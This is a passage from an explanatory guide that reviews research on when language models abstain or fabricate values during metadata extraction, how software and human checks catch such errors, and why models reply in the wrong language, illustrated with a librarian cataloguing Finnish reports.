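Larger models may respond somewhat better. Moon notes that four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' tests abstained more as the threshold rose. Once the threshold reached 75%, though, all four scored worse than a model that always abstains. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) agrees with RiskEval that frontier models largely ignore penalties in the prompt, but finds that penalties during training change behaviour. Models trained for one penalty also did better than a single model trained to adapt to different ones.

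Other instructions in a prompt can stop a model from abstaining, even if it was trained to do so. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow the threshold, and with the threshold at 75%, it answered only 1% of the questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that share to at least 93%. A librarian who adds a request for brevity to a working prompt should test it again.

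### Abstaining on questions that have an answer

An "unknown" option can also lead a model to abstain on questions it could have answered. Zipeng Ling, Shuliang Liu and colleagues call this "abstention inflation" in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 1,000 logic problems, each listing some facts and a conclusion that was either true or false.

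Adding "Unknown" as a third answer lowered average accuracy by 19.8 points, from about 79% to 59%. The models chose it for 34.5% of the problems. Accuracy fell most for GPT-5.4-nano on the harder of the two sets, from 61.9% to 23.2%. Adding "Unknown" as a fifth answer to questions with four options lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average.

The option also reduced the share of wrong answers from about 21% to 6%. Abstaining therefore replaced roughly 15 wrong answers and 20 correct ones in every 100. Even though every problem had an answer, the option is worth offering if a wrong answer does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

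To find out whether the models could have solved the problems they declined, the researchers asked again without the option. The models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = 0.66, \quad\text{so}\quad k = 0.32$$

By this estimate, the models could have solved about a third of the problems they declined to answer. The true share may be lower, because the follow-up message told the model to pay more attention and said the problem could be solved. GPT-5.4-nano scored 52.5% on the harder set, which is barely better than guessing.

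The models' explanations did not help. When asked whether a problem had been too difficult or was objectively unanswerable, the models chose "unanswerable" at least 94.6% of the time.

A random word worked almost as well as "Unknown" as the third answer. Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed abstention by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Ling and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from having an extra option rather than from what the option means.

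Their prompts suggest a simpler explanation. The version with a third answer also included a sentence asking whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined", and this sentence remained when the random word replaced "Unknown". It indicated that a conclusion might be undetermined, and the random word was the only label left for that verdict. The four-option questions had the extra answer but no such sentence, so the contrast between the two formats may partly reflect the difference between offering an option and stating that the answer may not exist.

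The study also looked for the layer at which "Unknown" overtakes the other two answers. It used a "logit lens", which converts the model's internal state after each layer into token scores as if that layer were the last. In three versions of Olmo-3-7B, it measured how much adding the "Unknown" option raised that answer's score relative to the other two. In the version trained on example answers, the relative score rose sharply in the last 8 of 33 layers and ended 11.7 higher with the option than without it. The increase was 5.4 in the base model and 0.6 in a version trained only by reinforcement learning after pretraining.

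This fits the late move towards abstention in the commit-abstain circuit, and it suggests that training on example answers is a major cause. It is weaker evidence that the model had the right answer and then overrode it, because the score of any newly permitted answer has to rise somewhere before the output. The researchers also acknowledge that they inferred the preserved answer from other results, and did not read "true" or "false" directly from the middle layers.

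A separate classifier that read the models' written reasoning failed to find the correct verdict in 34.4% of the texts without the option and 37.0% with it, a small change next to the fall in accuracy. But for the problems on which the models abstained, the reasoning pointed to the correct answer 40.6% of the time and to the opposite one 37.4% of the time, which is no better than chance. In one example, GPT-5.4-nano proved the conclusion in five steps when it had to choose between true and false. With "Unknown" available, it stopped after finding no direct support for one of the steps. In this case, the option seems to have ended the search before the model had an answer to override.

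Models abstained more often on problems that needed more steps. Among instruction-tuned Gemma models, larger ones abstained less often, and those with at least 26 billion parameters abstained at close to the rate of the base models. The percentages for the three commercial models may not apply to the public versions, because a partner company hosted the models and the researchers found that the hosted versions performed very differently.

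### Examples with empty fields

Besides describing when to abstain, a prompt can show it. *Prompts to Reduce Hallucinations* recommends giving the model a few statements labelled "TRUE", "FALSE" or "UNKNOWN" before the real task. It was a response to questions such as what year Tom Hanks went to the moon, for which models would often supply a date. For the groundwater report, the librarian could add a pair of examples:

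```text
The only date in the report: "Well 7, last measured 12 May 2020."
Record: date_status "not_stated", date null

Footer on page 38: "Published 3 March 2019."
Record: date_status "stated", date "2019-03-03"
```

The first example rules out a tempting wrong date, and the second shows that a date in an obscure place still counts. An example also shows exactly how to write the null, which a description may leave unclear.

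There is little evidence that such examples help. Moon tested three prompts on the 7-billion-parameter model, one of which contained eight examples. At a threshold of 75%, even the best of the three scored about the same as abstaining on every question. That is discouraging, but the task was to recall facts and judge confidence. Examples can show a model what counts as a publication date, but they can't teach it how likely it is to be right about a particular fact.

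The mix of examples may matter too. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, training a model on data in which half the problems were unanswerable made it worse at the solvable ones. Examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights, but if most of them end in null, they could similarly lead the model to treat null as the usual answer. The librarian can check for this by running the same reports with and without the examples.

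### Counting both kinds of error

Most of these studies measured only one kind of error, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether models abstain too little or too much. Kim and Jung's main results come from questions with no correct option. Moon and Wang and colleagues used questions that had answers. Ling and colleagues tested both by adding 600 logic problems for which "Unknown" was correct. The models chose it for 85.1% of these, compared with 34.5% of the problems that had an answer. They could largely tell the two groups apart, but they still answered some problems that had no answer and abstained on some that did.

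Whether the option helps therefore depends on how many questions have no answer. The table applies Ling and colleagues' average rates to 1,000 logic problems. Without the option, every answer to an undetermined problem is wrong.

| Undetermined problems | Correct without the option | Correct with it | Wrong without the option | Wrong with it | Wrongly declined with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 794 | 595 | 206 | 60 | 345 |
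| 200 | 635 | 646 | 365 | 78 | 276 |
| 400 | 476 | 697 | 524 | 96 | 207 |

The option increases the number of correct responses when more than about 19% of the problems are undetermined, and it reduces wrong answers in every row. The share of correct responses would fall by 20 points on a test with only solvable problems and rise by 85 points on a test with only undetermined ones.

The exact figures won't carry over to metadata, where looking for a printed date is easier than completing a proof. A clear description of when to abstain can also prevent much of the loss of correct answers, as it did in AbstentionBench. But a librarian who tests a new prompt only on undated reports won't notice if it also makes the model miss dates. The test should also include dated reports, some with the date in a footer or on the back cover. Ling and colleagues' models abstained most on the problems that took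 the most steps, so if every dated report had its date on the title page, the prompt would probably look safer than it is.

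## Checking a value before accepting it

Even a good prompt and schema won't prevent every fabrication, so software or a person can check each value before it enters the catalogue. The table lists the main checks, roughly in order of increasing effort.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Fabrications that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | The value and the report's text | Found or not found | A real date or DOI that belongs to something else |
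| Quotation match | The value, a quotation and a page number | Match or no match | A value with a genuine but irrelevant quotation |
| Confidence threshold | A token probability or stated confidence | Accept or withhold | A confident invention |
| Asking first whether the field is stated | The report and a field name | Yes or no | A value for a field wrongly marked as present |
| Repeated or second extraction | Several answers to one request | Agreement or disagreement | The same invention every time |
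| Human review | The value and its evidence | Accept, correct or reject | Anything the reviewer overlooks or never sees |

Most of these checks can only remove values. They can't recover a date that the model missed, and they sometimes reject a correct one.

### Searching for the value

A program can search the report for the returned DOI and reject the DOI if it doesn't appear there. This would catch the invented DOI in the groundwater record. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, matches legal references by number and year because these aren't abbreviated the way titles are. The program has to convert dates before searching for them, since the report may print "3 March 2019" where the record has "2019-03-03".

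The search doesn't catch a value that appears in the document but has a different role. A report's reference list may contain the DOIs of other works, and every well measurement has a date. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) therefore gives an invoice amount a higher score if it is next to a label such as "Amount Due:". It also compares fields, since an invoice date should come before the due date. The librarian's program could similarly flag a publication date earlier than the last measurement in the report.

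### Matching a quotation

A stricter check asks the model to show where it found each value. Nwatu, Amare and colleagues (2026), in *AtlasNLP*, used such a prompt to build a catalogue of language datasets and the countries they represent. The software marked the page breaks in each paper, and the prompt gave GPT-4o-mini these rules, among others:

- Do not guess or infer beyond the available evidence.
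- If the paper does not support a field, return "Not stated".
- For every other field, give a page number and a quotation of at most 20 words.

For a dated report, the librarian's version might return this:

```json
{
  "date": "2019-03-03",
  "evidence": {"page": 38, "quote": "Published 3 March 2019"}
}
```

A program then looks for the quotation on page 38 and checks that the date in it matches the value. If either step fails, the program blanks the field or sends it to a person.

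A quotation can fail to match its source even when the model didn't invent it. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) searched for 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals and found 90.1% word for word. Some of the rest came from a part of the database that the program didn't search. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), 7.7% of quotations were less than 80% similar to the PDF text. Leaving out text about tables and figures reduced this to 1.4%.

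Accepting near matches avoids some false alarms, but it is risky for dates. "12 May 2020" and "12 May 2021" are about 91% similar, so a wrong year would pass an 80% threshold. It is safer to allow small differences in words but require the digits to match exactly.

The larger gap is that a quotation can be genuine and still not support the value. Human auditors judged the country wrong in 187 of 400 records from the first AtlasNLP extraction, despite the rule about quotations. For example, the model assigned one dataset to the United States because its creators worked at the University of Pittsburgh, although the paper described the participants only as native English speakers. Matching quotations would not catch this error, because the affiliation does appear in the paper.

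*Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar error that passed a basic check but failed a stricter one. Two models extracted 76 fields from Chinese test records and gave a quotation for each value. The records gave a limit of 65 g for the vibration response but no threshold for aborting a test. One model, Qwen-plus, sometimes gave 65 g for both. The basic check accepted this because the quoted sentence contained "65 g". An extra rule for that field, requiring the quotation to mention aborting, removed the error.

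The librarian could likewise require a word such as "published" near the date, but many reports print a date on the title page without any such word. Strict rules reject many correct values. Wu and colleagues' program blanked 61 fields, of which 53 had been correct, and most of those 53 had shortened or incomplete quotations. Almost all the remaining values were correct, although the researchers had finalised the rules after seeing the errors.

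Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the field is empty. Suppose a check rejects half of the invented dates and 8% of the correct ones. In the earlier example, where 300 of 1,000 reports lack a date, the check removes 30 invented dates and 53 correct ones. If 900 lack a date, it removes 90 invented dates and 8 correct ones.

Some correct values have no quotation to match. The groundwater report probably doesn't state what language it is in, so a strict rule would blank a correct language field. AtlasNLP labels such cases separately. A dataset in Egyptian Arabic can have Egypt as an "inferred" country, while an "explicit" country needs direct evidence. The librarian could add "inferred" to the status values for fields where inference is acceptable.

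After the audit, Nwatu and colleagues tightened their criteria and reran the extraction with GPT-5.4-mini, adding a second pass that classed each proposed country as explicit, inferred or unsupported. The new pipeline left 97 of the 98 audited records with no supported country blank, but the team had drawn on those same records when tightening the criteria. Compared with a separate collection compiled by people, the pipeline gave an explicit country for only 87 of the 181 records that had one, though 94.7% of the countries it gave were right. It may have been right to omit some of the other 94, because the compilers could also consult sources other than the paper.

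### Confidence thresholds

A confidence threshold needs no further model calls if the service reports token probabilities. The program accepts values above a cut-off and withholds the rest. Two numbers describe the result:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{values accepted}}{\text{all values}}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{wrong values accepted}}{\text{values accepted}}$$

Suppose a model returns ten dates, three of them invented, with these confidence scores:

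| Score | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Right | Right | Right | Invented | Right | Right | Right | Invented | Right | Invented |

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Correct dates withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0 |
| 0.80 | 70% | 1 of 7 (14%) | 1 |
| 0.95 | 40% | 1 of 4 (25%) | 4 |

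The threshold of 0.80 removes two invented dates and one correct date. Raising it to 0.95 removes three more correct dates but no more invented ones, so the selective risk goes up. How well a threshold works depends on how well the scores separate correct values from wrong ones.

The scores may also be poorly calibrated. To set the cut-off, the librarian can score reports with known answers, choose the lowest cut-off that gives an acceptable selective risk, and confirm it on other reports.

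In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) tested these scores on fields that GPT-4o had extracted from invoices, about 27% of which were wrong. Token probability separated right from wrong values with an AUROC of 0.705, and the model's stated confidence did so with 0.692. With a cut-off of 50%, every value passed on both scores. A classifier based on how well each value and its label matched the scanned text had an AUROC of 0.896, and combining 40 signals raised this to 0.928.

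Recalibrating the combined score reduced the average gap between the score and real accuracy from 0.199 to 0.034, but left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.926. Recalibration makes a score easier to interpret, but not much better at ranking values. The gap was large again when Kumar applied the original classifier to shop receipts, so a new type of document needs its own calibration.

The paper's main result, 99.1% accuracy at 80% coverage, can't be right for the whole test set. If only 73.3% of the values are correct, even a perfect ranking would be only 73.3/80, or about 92%, accurate at that coverage.

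Confidence is even less useful when the model is given misleading text. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) tested three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on questions with no passage, with a correct passage, and with a passage that another model had rewritten to contain a plausible falsehood. They sampled 15 answers each time. On questions that a model usually answered correctly without a passage but incorrectly with the false one, its measured uncertainty stayed low or fell.

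Their uncertainty measure depends on the size of the logits, but token probabilities depend only on the differences between them, so the two don't necessarily rise and fall together. Following the passage would also be correct in an extraction task. The result still matters for the librarian, because a measurement date could mislead a model in the same way.

Without misleading passages, the signals' performance varied widely across the three models and three question sets. AUROC ranged from 0.545 to 0.806 for average token probability and from 0.530 to 0.779 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. Classifiers on internal activations usually did better, but they require access to those activations.

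### Asking first whether the field is stated

Another design splits extraction into two steps. In the first, the model answers only whether the report states a publication date. If it answers no, the program records null and stops. If it answers yes, the program sends a second request for the date. A wrong "yes" may lead to a fabricated date, and a wrong "no" always causes a false abstention.

Sommer, Till and Matthes (2026), in *sebis at CRF Filling 2026*, used this design to fill in forms from hospital notes about patients with breathing difficulties. Most fields had no answer in the notes. MedGemma-27B returned "y" or "n" for each field before any extraction. The second prompt still allowed "unknown", so the model could correct a wrong "y".

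| Design | Macro-F1 | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no examples | 0.330 | 92.4% | 0.3% |
| Two steps, no examples | 0.423 | 66.0% | 7.9% |
| One step, ten examples per field | 0.572 | 50.5% | 9.5% |
| Two steps, ten examples per field | 0.604 | 44.7% | 14.8% |

In each row, the two error figures and the true positives add up to 100%, so they seem to be shares of all results except correct blanks, not the rates at which the model invented or missed values.

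The extra step reduced the share of false positives but raised the share of false negatives. Examples helped more than the extra step, which is some evidence for including filled and empty fields in a prompt. However, both the examples and the internal test came from the official training set, which had only ten notes, so the gains may not carry over fully. The full design scored 0.55 on the official hidden test.

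The same idea failed badly in the hydropower study. Yoon and colleagues let the first step answer "YES", "NO" or "MAYBE", and a "MAYBE" also led to extraction. Judging by their description, their prompts included no worked examples. Either difference could have contributed to the failure, so a developer should measure how often the first step is wrong before relying on it.

### Repeating the extraction

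A program can also request the same field several times and keep the value only if most of the answers agree. *Correct and consistent extraction*, a University of Maryland teaching page, recommends this and reports little success with asking models to return "NA" or a confidence value.

Simple string comparison would treat "15 March 2021" and "2021-03-15" as different answers. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning first. *HalluScan* (2026) puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of answers in group *k*, the entropy is

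$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose ten samples give 15 March 2021 five times, "not stated" three times and 2020 twice. The entropy is 1.03, whereas it would be zero if all ten answers had the same meaning. If the five March dates were written in three formats, two in the first, two in the second and one in the third, counting each format as a different answer would raise the entropy to 1.56 and exaggerate the disagreement. Dates can be grouped without another model by converting every answer to one format.

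Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) designed the method to detect "confabulations", which they define in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* as arbitrary and incorrect answers. An invented publication date may well be arbitrary and change from sample to sample. But a model that fills a gap with the typical value, such as "fasted" for the monkeys, may give the same answer every time.

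If a model gives the same invented value in 95% of samples, five samples will all agree on it about 77% of the time. At 50%, the figure is only about 3%. Entropy measures how widely the model's answers vary, so it can be low when the model strongly favors one answer, whether or not the document supports it. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a case where five wrong answers share one meaning and the entropy is zero. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), LLaMA3-8B gave identical output in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations. Enums make this worse by leaving few values to choose from, as with GPT-5.5's repeated sentiment labels.

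Lowering the temperature to zero or fixing the random seed also makes samples agree, but that agreement is not evidence that a value is right. In Kumar's invoice test, agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.744, only slightly better than token probability, and cost five times as much.

Extracting values a second time with a different method can reveal more than repeating the same extraction. Kumar asked GPT-4o to fill in every field, then separately asked it to list whatever values it found in the document. A value that appears only in the first output is suspicious, because the model may have supplied it just to fill the field. Adding the second extraction raised the combined classifier's AUROC from 0.911 to 0.928.

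Asking a model to review existing values is less dependable. Wu and colleagues had two models check each other's output. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged five of Qwen-plus's seven known errors, with no false alarms. Qwen-plus flagged neither of DeepSeek's two errors and raised 13 false alarms. In three of the four sets of records, Qwen-plus's reviews called for the same unsupported abort threshold that it had produced itself.

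Yoon and colleagues had models review the values they had produced. The strictest review raised Llama 70B's precision from 58.6% to 69.1% and lowered its recall by just over one percentage point. For the three smallest models, precision fell to 3–5% while recall rose to 100%. Rejecting values can't raise recall, so something else must have changed between the two measurements, and the small models' results are weak evidence about self-review.

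### Combining checks

Different checks miss different errors, so a system can combine them. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* compared an instruction to abstain, a gate that blocks poorly supported answers, and both together. The gate used three scores between 0 and 1: agreement among three samples (*A*), stability when the question is reworded (*P*), and the share of the answer's content words found in the supplied text (*C*). It blocked the answer when

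$$1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3} > 0.55$$

The main test had only 50 questions, ten in each of five groups, and used three old OpenAI models. The table shows how often each model hallucinated.

| Model | No check | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The gate let GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answer seven of the ten questions whose two sources contradicted each other. The models consistently gave one source's answer, and the words of that answer appeared in the text. The instruction caught all ten conflicts, but it also made both models decline one of ten answerable questions, an error the gate alone did not cause. The combined system blocks an answer if it fails either check, so it also wrongly declined that question.

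For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the gate therefore added nothing to the instruction in this test. For GPT-3.5-turbo, it prevented one more hallucination than the instruction did, using about 22 model calls per question. On another 100 questions with no supplied text, GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62 with the instruction and on all 100 with the gate. But *C* is always zero without a text, which makes the gate more likely to block. Every question in that set also required abstention, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored the same.

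More recently, in the satellite study, Wu and colleagues tested three rules for combining checks, using 23 correct records and 16 errors they had planted in important fields. All three rules also included basic checks of units and plausibility.

| Rule for accepting a value | Correct records stopped | Planted errors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The quotation matches or the second model agrees | 0 of 23 | 2 of 16 |
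| The second model agrees | 0 of 23 | 0 of 16 |
| Neither check fails | 4 of 23 | 0 of 16 |

The two errors that passed were omissions, such as listing one aborted test run when there had been two. The quotations given for them were genuine, so only the second model's output revealed the problem. All the records came from a single test campaign. Two models could still give the same wrong date for a groundwater report.

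### Human review and the test set

People can review the values that the software withholds. The reviewer should see each value with its quotation and page, because checking one page is much quicker than reading the report. Checking a null takes longer because the reviewer has to search the whole report.

Reviewing only the withheld values would miss confident fabrications. In the example with ten dates, three fall below the threshold of 0.80 and go to the reviewer, but an invented date passes with a score of 0.96. The librarian should therefore also review a random sample of accepted values and nulls. The AtlasNLP audit uncovered the mistaken use of author affiliations by checking 400 records drawn at random.

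To evaluate the whole system, the librarian needs both reports that contain each field and reports known to lack it. Each field needs a separate label because a report can have a date but no DOI. The hardest tests for fabrication are undated reports with many measurement dates and reports without a DOI whose reference lists contain several. The librarian can easily make an undated report by deleting the date from a dated one, provided nothing else in the text reveals the date.

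The two errors need separate denominators:

$$\text{fabrication rate} = \frac{\text{values returned for absent fields}}{\text{absent fields}}$$

$$\text{false abstention rate} = \frac{\text{nulls returned for present fields}}{\text{present fields}}$$

Wrong values for present fields are a third category. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish null from a missing key, which helps separate abstentions from incomplete output. Reporting the rates before and after each check shows what the check removes and what it makes worse.

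Confirming a low fabrication rate takes many reports. If the system invents no dates in 60 undated reports, the true rate could still be about 5%. Ruling out a rate above 1%, which is about the rate needed in the earlier example with 900 undated reports, takes about 300 undated reports with no invented dates. The test reports should also be new to the system, because a rule written to fix the errors in one set of reports will look better on that set than on the next.

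## Answering in the wrong language

A record can contain no invented values and still be partly in the wrong language. If the librarian asks for the Finnish report's title and an English summary, the model may write the summary in Finnish. If that summary is accurate, checking its facts against the report won't reveal the mistake.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "language confusion" for a model's failure to reply in the language the user wants. The error can affect the whole reply, some of its lines, or a single word in an otherwise correct sentence. It can occur in monolingual use, where someone who writes in Korean expects a reply in Korean without having to ask for it. It can also occur in cross-lingual use, where the user asks in one language for a reply in another, such as by ending an English request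 with "Reply in Turkish".

### One record in two languages

The librarian's request doesn't quite fit either situation, because a correct record contains both languages.

| Field | Correct language | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Finnish, exactly as printed | An English translation |
| Summary | English, as requested | Finnish, like the report |
| Names in the summary | Finnish, unless an official English name exists | A made-up translation |
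| Keywords | The language of the catalogue's subject list | A mixture of the two |

In *OLA*, Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers of English and Korean which language a reply should use when the instruction is in one language and the text in the other. For summaries, explanations and answers to questions, they expected the language of the instruction. For edits and continuations, they expected the language of the text. Copying a title was not among the tasks, but it clearly belongs with edits and continuations.

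A translated title also resembles a fabricated one, since the report doesn't have that title. The text search described earlier would usually catch it, because the English words don't appear in a Finnish PDF.

### The Language Confusion Benchmark

Marchisio and colleagues work at Cohere, which makes the Command models. Their benchmark covers 15 languages with 2,600 monolingual and 4,500 cross-lingual prompts. The program fastText identifies the language of each line in a response. The line-level pass rate is the share of responses in which every line is in the right language.

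The word-level pass rate is the share of responses with no stray English words, among those that pass the line-level test. It applies to six languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Arabic and Korean, where English is easy to spot. This rate can mislead on its own, because a model that answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts entirely in English has a line-level rate of 1% but could have a word-level rate of 100%, based on the one remaining response. The benchmark therefore also reports the harmonic mean of the two rates, which in this case is about 2%.

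| Model | Line-level pass rate, monolingual | Line-level pass rate, cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 73.0% | 69.0% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| Command R | 98.6% | 68.1% |
| Command R+ | 99.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.1% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99.3% | 90.3% |

The Llama models mostly failed by answering in English. Llama 3 passed every English prompt, 8% of the Chinese ones and none of the Korean ones. Mixtral was much more likely than the others to insert English words, with a monolingual word-level rate of 73.7%.

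Complicated requests caused more errors. GPT-4 Turbo passed 96.6% of one set of simple cross-lingual prompts but only 77.7% of a set with several instructions and a long text. Marchisio and colleagues found no clear effect of length, so they attribute the drop to complexity.

The benchmark provides little evidence about metadata because the researchers removed prompts that call for a short phrase, a list, code or a data format, to make language detection reliable. They also left out requests about a document in another language. *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative measure, Language Confusion Entropy, which uses the distribution of languages instead of a pass-or-fail score.

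### Newer models and mixed-language requests

Later models do much better on the same benchmark. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports line-level pass rates of 98.7% monolingually and 91.0% cross-lingually for Llama 3.1 8B. The earlier Llama 3 model, which was much larger, scored 46.0% and 30.3%.

The cross-lingual prompts in that benchmark are all in English. Another set of questions has prompts in seven languages, including German, Basque and Chinese, that end with an instruction such as "Answer in French!" On that set, Llama 3.1's pass rate was 33.1% and Qwen 2.5 7B's was 58.0%. The two sets differ in other ways, but Sterz and colleagues attribute most of the gap between them to the language of the prompt, because the models tended to reply in that language.

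Commercial models rarely mix scripts. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested them on translations into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. They used only sentences whose reference translation has no Latin letters, so any Latin letter in the output counted as an error.

| Model | Responses with stray Chinese or Japanese characters | Responses with stray Latin letters |
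|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.27% | 5.07% |

At these rates, 10,000 translations would include between 35 and about 500 with stray Latin letters.

Requests that mix languages cause far more trouble. *Evaluating LLMs' Language Confusion in Code-switching Context* (Oh, Yoo and Oh, 2025) found that even leading models were highly inconsistent when prompts mixed English and Korean. *OLA*, a larger study that followed in January 2026, included English questions containing a few Korean phrases, to which native speakers expected an English reply. Gemini 3 Pro replied in English to 21.7% of these and GPT-5.1 to 24.4%. When a Korean question contained English phrases, the models replied in Korean more than 99% of the time.

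The bias also occurs with Chinese. GPT-5.1 replied in English to only 8.8% of English questions that contained Chinese phrases. When the instruction and the text were in different languages, as in the librarian's request, the five models in the study replied in the expected language 58–68% of the time.

All five models could write in either language, as shown by their nearly perfect pass rates when the prompt named one. But users specified the language of the reply in only 45 of 335 real conversations that mixed Korean and English.

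Oh and colleagues also examined what influences the reply language when the prompt doesn't specify one. A higher proportion of Korean letters in the prompt made a Korean reply more likely, as did a Korean word at the very end, whatever its role in the sentence. Asking the models to choose a language before answering often made the results worse. More than 92% of the replies matched the chosen language, so the error was usually in the choice.

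Irrelevant text can also change the language of the answer. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, placed a Hindi sentence before 500 English trivia questions. The sentence said it was unrelated to the question and should be ignored. Llama 3.1 8B still used Hindi script in 58.2% of its answers.

The scoring program counted 71.0% of this model's answers as hallucinations because they were neither abstentions nor matches for the reference answer. The researchers then looked at 148 questions that the model had answered correctly without the Hindi sentence and in Hindi script with it. In 120 cases the Hindi-script answer was still right, such as "Colombia" in Hindi letters. Counting these as correct lowers the hallucination rate to 47.0%, compared with 41.6% for the same questions without the Hindi sentence. Language confusion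 therefore accounts for about 24 points of the 29-point rise in the apparent hallucination rate.

The other four models rarely switched script, but three of them abstained much more often. Qwen 2.5 3B declined 73% of the questions, up from 35%. All five models date from 2023 and 2024. *OLA* includes the newest commercial models, but Google and OpenAI have since released several more, and nobody appears to have published comparable scores for them.

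### What happens at a confusion point

A confusion point is the position of the first token in the wrong language. Marchisio and colleagues examined nine of them in Command R's answers to 15 Chinese prompts. The software sampled each token from the "nucleus", the smallest group of top candidates whose probabilities add up to at least 75%. The nucleus contained 3.56 tokens on average at the confusion points, compared with 1.61 elsewhere. At these points, the probability was spread across several plausible candidates, including an English word. In one case, "called" ranked third with a 22% probability, and the software picked it by chance.

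Zhang and colleagues found a different pattern in Qwen3-8B. At its confusion points, the wrong-language token was the most likely candidate 56.74% of the time, but a token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time.

The first figure is why greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, does so little for this model. Suppose the wrong-language token has a probability of 60% at one position and 40% at another. Sampling picks it once on average across the two positions (0.6 + 0.4). Greedy decoding always picks it at the first and never at the second, so it also makes one error. In the study, greedy decoding reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%.

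Part of the problem lies in how a model calculates its scores. Each token has its own list of numbers, or vector, and its logit depends on how well that vector matches the model's internal state:

$$z_i = \lVert h \rVert \, \lVert e_i \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

Here *h* is the internal state, *e<sub>i</sub>* is the vector for token *i*, and θ<sub>i</sub> is the angle between them. The length of *e<sub>i</sub>* varies between candidates, while *h* stays the same, so when two tokens match the state equally well, the one with the longer vector gets the larger score. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens have vectors among the longest 5%, compared with 0.14% of tokens in scripts other than Chinese, Japanese and Latin. Such a bias could push Chinese words into Hebrew or Thai text, but it can't explain confusion between English and Chinese, which both have many long vectors.

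### The part played by English

Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, used a refined version of the logit lens to see which tokens ranked highest at each layer of Llama 3 8B. In the early and middle layers, most of the top ten candidates were English, even when the prompt was in Arabic or Turkish. Words in the right language overtook English in the last few layers when the model went on to answer in that language, but not when it was about to switch to English.

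As in the commit-abstain experiments, the final layers sometimes fail to override an earlier default.

A single token can determine the language of everything after it. Nie and colleagues tested this by replacing only the token at the confusion point, where the output switches to the wrong language, with the one chosen by a version of the model trained on many languages. The average line-level pass rate rose from 36.5% to 68.9%, compared with 96.8% for the multilingual version, so one correct token was often enough, but not always. The most influential neurons at these points were mostly in the final layers, and editing just 100 neurons substantially reduced the confusion.

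English-heavy post-training seems to be a major cause of answers in the wrong language. Across six of the benchmark's languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Vietnamese, the average monolingual pass rate was 94.7% for the base version of Llama 3 70B and 12.1% for the instruction-tuned version. Marchisio and colleagues tested this directly on the base version of Command R. Training it on English examples alone lowered its monolingual pass rate from 86.2% to 77.8%, while training it with 10% of the examples in other languages raised the rate to 98.3%.

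*OLA* shows that post-training can also make models more likely to answer in the wrong language. In two model families, the versions trained on human preferences were more likely than the base models to reply in Korean when the user expected English.

### Instructions, examples and sampling

Naming the language in the prompt is the easiest remedy and usually the most effective. Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng (2026), in *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, had Llama 3 8B summarise news in eight languages. For five of those languages, the table shows how often the whole summary was in the wrong language. The last column gives the results for a method that raises the scores of tokens in the right language.

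| Language | No language named | Language named | Scores raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 92.5% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| Chinese | 98.9% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| French | 40.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
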